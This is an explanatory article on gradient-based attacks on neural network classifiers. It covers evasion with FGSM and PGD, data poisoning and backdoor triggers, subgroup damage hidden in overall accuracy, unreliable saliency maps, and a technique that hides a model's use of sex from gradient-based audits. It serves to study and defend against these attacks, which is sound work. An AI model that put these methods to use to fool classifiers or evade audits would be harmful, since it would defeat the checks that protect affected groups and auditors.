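# Gradient-based attacks on neural network classifiers: adversarial inputs, poisoned training data and unequal effects on subgroups

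## Classifiers, gradients, attackers and error rates by group

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a PDF file, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes the class through a long series of arithmetic steps, using constants called weights that are learned from examples with known answers. Nearly every step is smooth, so anyone who has the weights can use calculus to find the small changes to an input that would most change the result. Attackers can use such calculations to make an adversarial input, which is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the trained classifier gets it wrong. They can also use them for data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained classifier has the faults they want.

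Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. Much of the recent work concerns chatbots and image generators, but classifiers remain in wide use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) judged that predictive systems still dominated industrial applications of AI. The damage from an attack on such a system can fall almost entirely on one class of objects or one group of people, and overall accuracy, the figure usually reported, may hardly change.

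### From features to a decision

A classifier takes as input a list of numbers called features. For an image, these are the brightness values of the pixels; for a loan application, they might be income, debts and years in the current job. The network uses the features to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the largest logit.

Logits can take any size or sign, which makes them awkward to read. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the number for class k is

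pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and ships produces the logits 2, 1 and −1. Softmax converts these to 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for ship. People read these as probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that the network is right 70.5% of the time when it gives that figure.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.35 if the picture shows a cat and 1.35 if it shows a dog.

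The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits tie. For example, the network might classify inputs on one side as "cat" and inputs on the other as "dog". An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed so that it crosses the boundary, though a person would still see the same thing in it.

### Two gradients from one calculation

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each adjustable number. The loss depends on both the weights and the features, so it has two gradients, one for each set.

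The parameter gradient measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight while the example is held fixed. Training takes many small steps against this gradient, each of which lowers the loss a little. The input gradient measures how the loss, or one of the outputs, changes with a small change in each feature while the weights are held fixed. An attacker who wants to cause an error changes the input along the input gradient of the loss to increase the loss.

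Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, computes both by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, backwards from the output. With cross-entropy loss, the first step gives a derivative for each logit equal to the softmax probability of that class, minus one if the class is the correct one. For the cat picture, the derivatives are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035, so raising the cat logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it.

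A small network shows where the two gradients part. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that dates from 2013, work through a network with a single hidden layer. Hidden unit k multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight vₖᵢ, adds up the results with a constant, and squashes the sum into a value aₖ between 0 and 1. The output g is a squashed sum of the hidden values with weights wₖ. Working backwards from the output, the signal that arrives at hidden unit k is

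sₖ = g(1 − g) · wₖ · aₖ(1 − aₖ)

From there one more multiplication gives either derivative:

- with respect to the weight vₖᵢ: sₖ · xᵢ
- with respect to the feature xᵢ: s₁v₁ᵢ + s₂v₂ᵢ + …, summed over all hidden units

(Multiplying both by the derivative of the loss with respect to g gives the derivatives of the loss.) Ordinary training doesn't require the second line, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate it with roughly the computation of one training step on one example.

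The factor g(1 − g) shrinks towards zero as the output approaches 0 or 1, so a very confident network can have an input gradient close to zero. Biggio and colleagues encountered this when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attack stalled on most files when it followed only the gradient, which made the neural networks seem much more robust than support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The attack evaded the networks once the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards the typical legitimate file, so a small input gradient is weak evidence of safety.

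### How large a change the attacker may make

If there were no limit on the change, an attacker could easily fool a classifier by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. They commonly measure the change in one of three ways, each of which treats it as a list of differences, one per feature.

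- The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them up, take the square root.
- The L0 norm is the number of features that changed at all, by whatever amount. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

Research on image attacks often uses a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The budget therefore allows each stored value to change by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a person will usually not notice the difference in the image.

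The choice of norm matters a good deal, as two changes to a colour image can show. The image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 features.

| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The two perturbations are almost equal in the L2 norm, but the second is about thirty times larger in the L-infinity norm, and the first is larger in the L0 norm.

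All of these approximate what the attacker has to preserve, and they fit less well outside images. A spammer has to keep the message readable. Someone disguising a malicious PDF can easily add objects to the file, but removing them may corrupt it, so Biggio and colleagues allowed keyword counts only to increase. In a table of loan applicants, a shift of 0.03 in a rescaled income column and the same shift in a count of past defaults are not comparable, and the second may be impossible.

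### Where the attacks came from

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, while leaving the message readable. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) described a gradient-based attack that moved one mislabelled training image step by step in the direction that most increased the trained classifier's errors. In example runs on telling two handwritten digits apart, that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, though the training set held only 100 images. The PDF attacks followed in 2013. The same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) independently reported that tiny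 changes defeated deep image classifiers too, and coined the term "adversarial examples". One of the paper's digit classifiers got every training image wrong after changes with an average size of 0.065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, while random noise more than four times that size produced errors on 4.3% of the images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that linear classifiers have the same problem, as the spam filters had already shown, although many readers had taken it for a flaw peculiar to deep networks.

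### What attackers know, change and want

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they occur, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and the attacker's goal.

White-box attackers are assumed to know the most. They know the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly. Under NIST's definition, they also know the training data. Few real attackers know all this, but researchers study the white-box case because a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers.

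Hiding a model's weights gives limited protection. An attacker can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, compute gradients on it, and try the resulting inputs on the target. Using surrogates trained on just 100 files that the target had labelled, Biggio and colleagues evaded their PDF detectors only slightly less often than with full knowledge. An attacker can also use queries alone. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. If it returns only the predicted class, the attacker can search along the decision boundary. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks with little or no inside knowledge are usually called black-box, and those between black-box and full knowledge are called gray-box.

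Criminals may not use gradient-based attacks in practice. In a study cited by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial inputs, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. Gradient-based results are better read as measurements of how vulnerable a classifier is than as descriptions of current crime.

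The other three axes combine into a handful of recognised attacks.

| When | What the attacker changes | Goal | Usual name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test time | The input | A wrong decision on that input | Evasion |
| Training time | Training examples | Errors in general | Availability poisoning |
| Training time | Training examples | A wrong decision on one chosen input | Targeted poisoning |
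| Training time | Training examples | Errors on one subgroup, including members the attacker has never seen | Subpopulation attack |
| Both | Training examples, then the input | A wrong decision whenever a trigger is present | Backdoor poisoning |

NIST classifies subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning, though they aim at a whole subgroup of the data rather than a few chosen items.

Poisoners also differ in whether they control the labels. Those who do can insert examples with false labels. Often, though, another party labels the data. For example, attackers can submit files to a malware-sharing platform, but the files are labelled using antivirus signatures. Attackers who cannot choose the labels can use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has the label a human would give it.

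Backdoors differ from the other attacks because the attacker acts twice, first on the training data and later on the input to the trained network. In the first backdoor attack, from 2017, Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The network learned to associate the patch with that class. It then assigned any image with the patch to the chosen class, while its results on other images gave the owner little reason for suspicion. The trigger can also be a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings that Wenger and colleagues used against face recognition. Clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, usually require more poisoned examples.

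The word "targeted" often causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Some researchers use it for attacks on particular inputs or victims, while others use it for attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer, such as making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Biggio and Roli distinguish these as attack specificity and error specificity.

### Error rates by group

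A subgroup is any part of the data with its own reported error rate, such as a class, a cluster of similar inputs, or a demographic group. The overall error rate is the average of the subgroup rates, weighted by size. If an attack raises the error rate of only one subgroup, the overall rate rises by that increase times the subgroup's share of the data.

If a subgroup makes up 1% of the data and poisoning raises its error rate from 10% to 60%, the overall error rate rises by 0.01 × 50, or half a percentage point. With a steady error rate of 5% for everyone else, the overall rate goes from 5.05% to 5.55%. On a test set of 2,000 examples, random sampling gives that rate a standard error of about half a point, so the owner would have no good reason to look further. Breaking the results down by subgroup exposes the damage, but the estimate is imprecise because the test set holds only about 20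 members of the subgroup. An error rate of 60% measured on 20 examples has a standard error of 11 points.

When the groups consist of people, researchers define them by a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex or age, and compare more than error rates. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) lists equal accuracy across groups as one of several competing fairness criteria. Two others come up often in work on attacks.

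Statistical parity requires the same rate of positive decisions, such as loan approvals, in each group. The statistical parity difference is the gap between those rates. Equalized odds, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) by Hardt, Price and Srebro, accounts for the true outcome. It requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay (equal true positive rates) and among people who would default (equal false positive rates). The equalized odds difference is commonly the larger of the gaps in these two rates, though some authors average them.

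The measures can give very different results. For example, three lenders might each assess 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would. All three judge group A perfectly and differ only in how they treat group B.

| Treatment of group B | Overall accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves exactly the 30 who would repay | 100% | 30 points | 0 |
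| Approves only 15 of those 30 | 92.5% | 45 points | 50 points |
| Approves all 30, plus 30 who would default | 85% | 0 | 43 points |

*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) uses the case in the first row to motivate equalized odds. When repayment rates differ between groups, even a classifier that is always right violates statistical parity. The lower rows matter more for interpreting experiments on attacks. If an attacker moved a lender from the second row to the third, the number of wrong decisions would double, with all of them in group B, but both fairness measures would improve.

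## What the gradient of a prediction shows about its input

If the entry for one pixel in an input gradient is 0.4, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.004. People who want to explain a prediction look for the largest entries, which mark the features that most influence the output. Attackers look for the same entries because a small change there has the largest effect. However, the two groups usually compute gradients of different quantities.

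### The gradient of a score and the gradient of the loss

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make saliency maps, which are pictures of how strongly each pixel affects the score for one class. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score S for a class is approximately

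S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀)

where w is the gradient of S at I₀. The entries of w then play the part of the weights. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues ran backpropagation once, took the absolute value of each entry, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

Their network was trained on labels that named the object in each image but not its position, yet the maps located objects fairly well. Combined with a standard method for separating regions by colour, the maps gave an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest for locating objects. The winner, which was also trained on positions, had an error rate of 29.9%.

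Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit and not the softmax output, because the softmax output for a class can also rise when the logits of the other classes fall. Attackers want to exploit exactly that, so they generally use the loss. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits. For the earlier cat picture, it is

−0.295 × (gradient of the cat logit) + 0.259 × (gradient of the dog logit) + 0.035 × (gradient of the ship logit)

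Suppose brightening one pixel raises the cat and dog logits equally and leaves the ship logit unchanged. The pixel could have one of the highest values in the saliency map for "cat", but its two contributions to the loss gradient nearly cancel (−0.295 + 0.259 = −0.036). This is because changing the pixel does little to make the picture look more like a dog than a cat. Saliency maps also discard the sign of each entry, which an attacker needs to know whether to brighten or darken the pixel.

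### A logistic classifier worked in full

Logistic regression is simple enough to work through by hand. It chooses between two classes using a single logit, z, the sum of each feature times its weight. The probability of the positive class is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is what softmax gives when the other class has a logit of zero.

Suppose a logistic classifier has four features with weights 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 and no added constant. For the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the logit is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1. The probability p of the positive class is therefore 0.731, so the classifier predicts that class. The derivative of p with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ, or 0.197 times the feature's weight wᵢ. If the positive class is correct, the loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to feature i is −(1 − p)wᵢ.

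| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight (gradient of the logit) | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient of the probability | 0.393 | −0.197 | 0.098 | −0.098 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.538 | 0.269 | −0.134 | 0.134 |
| Value after the worst change of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The probability gradient is accurate only for small changes to the input. If the first feature falls by 0.5, the gradient gives an estimate of 0.534 for the new probability, but the logit falls to 0 and the true probability is 0.5.

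Now let an attacker change every feature by at most ε. Changing feature i by δᵢ moves the logit by wᵢδᵢ. The most the attacker can take off the logit with that feature is ε|wᵢ|, by moving it a full ε against the sign of its weight. The features do not interact, so the attacker can do this to all four at once, and the largest possible fall in the logit is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄|) = 4ε

A budget of 0.25 therefore brings the logit to 0, which is the decision boundary. A budget of 0.3 brings the logit to −0.2 and the probability to 0.450, so the classifier switches to the other class. The attacker moves the fourth feature as far as the first, although its gradient is a quarter as large. An L-infinity budget limits each feature separately, so moving the fourth feature less would not let the attacker move the others further.

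An L2 budget limits the L2 length of the whole change, so the most efficient change alters each feature in proportion to its weight. The shortest distance to the boundary is |z| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. Here that is 1/√5.5, or 0.426, and the change is (−0.364, 0.182, −0.091, 0.091). This change is shorter than the best one under the L-infinity budget, which has an L2 length of 0.5, but its largest entry has magnitude 0.364 rather than 0.25. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a small adversarial change exists whenever |z| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

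### Why many tiny changes add up

With four features, the attacker had to move each one by a quarter of the scale, which is a noticeable change. Images have thousands of features, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that this makes them so easy to attack. If n features have weights with an average size of m, changing each feature by ε can move the logit by ε·m·n. The effect on the logit therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no feature changes by more than ε.

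A linear classifier for colour images might have n = 3,072 features and weights with an average size of m = 0.01. If an attacker moves every value by ε = 8/255 in the worst direction, the logit moves by 0.96. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, noise typically shifts the logit by ε·m·√n, or 0.017, which is about 55 times less. This fits the early result from Szegedy and colleagues, in which tiny adversarial changes made a digit classifier fail, while much larger random changes mostly did not. Adding features helps the attacker only if the weights shrink more slowly than the number of features grows. If the average weight fell in proportion to 1/n, the attacker would gain nothing from extra features.

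The calculation is exact for logistic regression. The paper applied it to a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The digits remained legible because each pixel is more or less either ink or blank paper. The added pattern was the signs of the weights, and to a person it looks unrelated to 3s and 7s.

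The paper's more ambitious claim was that deep networks fail for the same reason. Designers prefer nearly linear components because they are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method, which calculates a single step as if the whole network were linear, fooled deep networks on most test images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and that paper's method computes exactly where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. The original images and their adversarial versions lay on different pieces, and the line towards the adversarial version crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction.

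This refutes the strict version of the claim, in which both inputs lie on the same piece. A looser version could still be right, because a path can bend slightly many times and remain nearly straight, and the argument requires only that the small effects add up.

Sensitivity to small differences is also useful to a classifier. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of an image network, which is normally linear, as in logistic regression, with a rule that picks the class whose average internal representation is nearest to the input's. Under small attacks, the network with the new rule kept much more of its accuracy than the original, even though both had only ordinary training. According to Wang's analysis, however, the new rule is less able to detect the slight differences that separate similar classes.

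### Patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice

The linear argument explains how a faint pattern can change a logit by a large amount, but not why training would give such a pattern any weight. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training gives these patterns weight because they predict the class.

They use "feature" in a broader sense than usual, for any number calculated from the whole input, such as how furry the animal in a photograph looks. With two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is clearly above zero. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. Other useful features are non-robust. Ordinary training does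 not distinguish between the two kinds, since either lowers the loss.

To test whether useful non-robust features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Add a small adversarial perturbation so that an ordinary trained network classifies the image as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
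3. Label it "cat", and do the same to the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, became cats. They ran both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

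| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on unaltered restricted ImageNet test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the strongest evidence. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer, so a network that learned to label anything that looks like a dog as a cat would get the real dogs in the test set wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned a good deal from the perturbations themselves.

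In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs that are regenerated as the model changes. They built new training images that matched the originals in the features this network used and in little else. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with fairly good robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. When they built the images from an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the training data, not only from how networks learn.

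The theory also helps explain why attacks computed on a surrogate model often work on the real one, because two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used one network to make the fixed-rule images, then trained five new networks, each of a different design, on them. The first network's adversarial inputs most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

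Several research groups responded in the online journal *Distill*. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information about the new class leaks into the randomly relabelled images, enough to produce a small amount of test accuracy. This leakage does not explain the fixed-rule result, where the visible information is misleading. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial inputs that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial inputs are therefore just faults of a particular network, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their theory does not cover every case. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical groups could not refute the experiments and instead replicated and extended them.

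Later disagreement has been more about interpretation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues judged whether features were useful under only one way of training, and proposes calling a feature truly useful only if it helps under several. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. On that account, much of the vulnerability would come from the network rather than the data.

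Non-robust features also matter for privacy. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that use a face recogniser's gradients to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. The more an existing defence reduced robust accuracy, the more it reduced this leakage (R² = 0.95). The researchers then trained a network to rely on non-robust features. The share of reconstructions in which a separate network recognised the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the new training method produced more accurate classifiers than rival defences. This is good evidence that a network can classify well using patterns that mean nothing to people, though relying on them leaves it more exposed to adversarial inputs.

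### Where the output is flat

The attacks on PDF detectors already showed that a very confident network can have a gradient near zero and still be easy to fool. In the logistic example, multiplying all four weights by ten leaves the decision boundary where it was, and an attacker still needs a budget of exactly 0.25 to reach it. But the logit is now 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The gradient of the probability with respect to the first feature drops from 0.393 to 0.0009, while the gradient of the logit rises from 2 to 20. The two classifiers make the same decision on every input, but the rescaled one looks about 400 times less sensitive if the probability is differentiated and ten times more sensitive if the logit is.

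Researchers call this saturation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two methods meant to deal with it. One multiplies the gradient by the input. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the original logistic example, integrated gradients gives (0.277, −0.046, 0.046, −0.046), which adds up to the rise in probability from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.731. With weights ten times as large, it gives (0.600, −0.100, 0.100, −0.100), so the first feature no longer disappears.

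The outputs of some models are flat almost everywhere. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, to recognise phishing web addresses, and then attacked it. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged and the estimated gradient is zero. An attack that relied on such estimates left the classifier with an accuracy of 98%, averaged over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. A random search that used no gradients cut this average to 36%. These are single runs on 300 test examples, but the gap is far too large to be explained by chance, and giving the gradient-based attack more queries made no difference. Defences can flatten a neural network's output in a similar way without making the network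 any safer.

Even an informative gradient describes only one input and those close to it. Rajhans and Khawarev also trained a small neural network on the phishing data and explained its predictions with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. The features with the largest input gradients also had the SHAP values that changed most when an attacker perturbed the input. The explanations were therefore least stable for the features that an attacker has most reason to change.

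### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Plain gradients produce noisy images, and researchers have devised many variants that look better. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the better-looking maps depend on the network. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the map changed. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

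Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each step on the way back to the input, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no training.

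In maps made with integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the entries lost all relation to the originals almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from a baseline, so the input's shapes appear in the map whatever the gradient contains. Someone checking these maps by eye could easily mistake a network trained on random labels for a working one.

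*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the result of the randomisation tests depends on the images and the task. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the tests when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation may therefore have failed earlier partly because the photographs had a single central object, in which almost any map that follows edges looks reasonable. Passing the tests also does not prove that a map is right, since for most networks nobody knows what the correct map would be.

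### A zero gradient on a protected attribute

*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) showed that an auditor can't reliably rule out sex discrimination in a lender's model by checking that the gradient with respect to the column recording sex is close to zero. The check is unreliable for two reasons.

A model whose gradient on a protected attribute is zero can still treat groups unequally, partly because other features can stand in for that attribute. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with five people and a model that uses one ordinary feature and ignores age. It approves both of the older people who deserve a good outcome and rejects the only young person, who also deserves one. The gradient on age is zero, but the approval rate among deserving applicants is 100% for older people and 0% for young people. Proxies produce the same effect on a larger scale. If 90%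 of group A and 10% of group B live in a certain district, and a lender approves everyone who lives there and no one else, the statistical parity difference is 80 percentage points, although group membership has no direct effect on any decision.

The other reason is that a developer can train a model to hide its use of the attribute. Dimanov and colleagues took trained networks and continued training with an extra term in the loss:

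new loss = L + (α/n) × (|∂L/∂a₁| + … + |∂L/∂aₙ|)

Here aᵢ is the value of the protected attribute for person i, n is the number of people in the training data, and α, which they set to 3, determines how heavily to penalise a visible gradient. They tried this on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending, and accuracy changed little. In the income data, integrated gradients ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before the extra training and for about five afterwards. With LIME, which perturbs inputs and does not use the network's gradients, the count fell from about 4,000 to 29. Unfairness rose by some measures and fell by others, with no consistent pattern.

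The networks still used the attribute. In a workshop version of the paper, Dimanov and colleagues compared them with networks trained while the attribute was held constant, and the networks with the hidden gradient were clearly more accurate. They could use the attribute while hiding its gradient because an attribute coded as 0 or 1 takes no values in between. Suppose that a logit includes the term 2(3a² − 2a³), where a is the attribute. The slope of this term is zero at both a = 0 and a = 1, but its value is 0 for one group and 2 for the other, which is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 88%.

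An auditor could expose this trick by switching the recorded attribute and comparing the two outputs. The same test would not detect discrimination by the lender that relies on the district, because the outputs would be identical. To find it, the auditor has to compare approval and error rates between the groups.

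## Turning gradients into adversarial inputs

The four-feature logistic classifier was easy to attack because its logit has the same gradient everywhere, so one calculation gives the worst possible change. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so an attacker has to search. The standard search methods differ mainly in how often they recompute the gradient and how they limit the size of the change.

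### Two ways to state the problem

The attacker can fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. Write x for the original input, y for its correct class, δ for the change and L for the loss. The problem is then

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for whichever norm defines the perturbation budget. Alternatively, the attacker can fix the outcome and look for the smallest change:

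minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ that make the predicted class differ from y

In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid input, which for an image means pixel values between 0 and 1. For the logistic classifier with the L-infinity norm, the answer to the second problem is 0.25. The first problem therefore has a solution that fools the classifier when the budget is above 0.25, but not when it is below.

Both versions accept any wrong class, which researchers call an untargeted goal. With a targeted goal, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and lowers L(x + δ, t) instead of raising L(x + δ, y). The two goals can pull an input in quite different directions. For the earlier picture with softmax outputs of 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for ship, an untargeted step raises the dog logit, because "dog" is the easiest mistake to produce. An attacker who wants "ship" moves the picture along

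−0.705 × (gradient of the cat logit) − 0.259 × (gradient of the dog logit) + 0.965 × (gradient of the ship logit)

and so pushes the dog logit down as well.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used targeted attacks because untargeted ones on ImageNet often produced uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Their target for each image was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the smallest change. They report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest one, and comparisons of success rates should take the choice of target into account.

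### One long step or many short ones

The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. Every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range. For the logistic classifier, the signs are (−, +, −, +), which gives the last row of the earlier table. The attack takes one run of backpropagation.

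Its weak point is that the gradient at the starting point may be wrong about places further away. Consider a classifier's margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. Suppose the margin depends on the changes a and b to two features as follows:

margin = 0.2 − 0.3a − 0.4b + max(0, a − 0.25)

The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.5. At the start, raising either feature lowers the margin, so the fast gradient sign method raises both by 0.5. But once a passes 0.25, the last term becomes positive and raising a increases the margin. The step ends at (0.5, 0.5) with a margin of 0.10, so the classifier still classifies the input correctly. A shorter single step would also fail, because the margin never falls below 0.025 along that diagonal.

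Now let the attacker move by only 0.1 at a time and recompute the gradient after each step.

| Position (a, b) | Margin | Direction of the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.20 | raise a, raise b |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.13 | raise a, raise b |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.06 | raise a, raise b |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.04 | lower a, raise b |
| (0.2, 0.4) | −0.02 | decision has changed |

The fourth step succeeds because the attacker can tell from the gradient at (0.3, 0.3) that a has gone too far. If the attacker continues, the next point is (0.3, 0.5). The step after that would take b to 0.6, which exceeds the budget, so the attacker moves b back to 0.5 and reaches (0.2, 0.5), with a margin of −0.06. The search then alternates between these two points. The lowest margin within the budget is −0.075, at (0.25, 0.5), and the attacker would need smaller steps to reach it.

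Kurakin and colleagues call this procedure the basic iterative method. The version that became standard is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run from random starting points. With an L-infinity budget it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
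2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point and move every feature by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back, which means moving any feature that has gone too far to the nearest value that is both within ε of the original and within the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Optionally, start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

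Projected gradient descent is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. If the total change to the input is then longer than ε, the attacker projects it by shrinking it to length ε.

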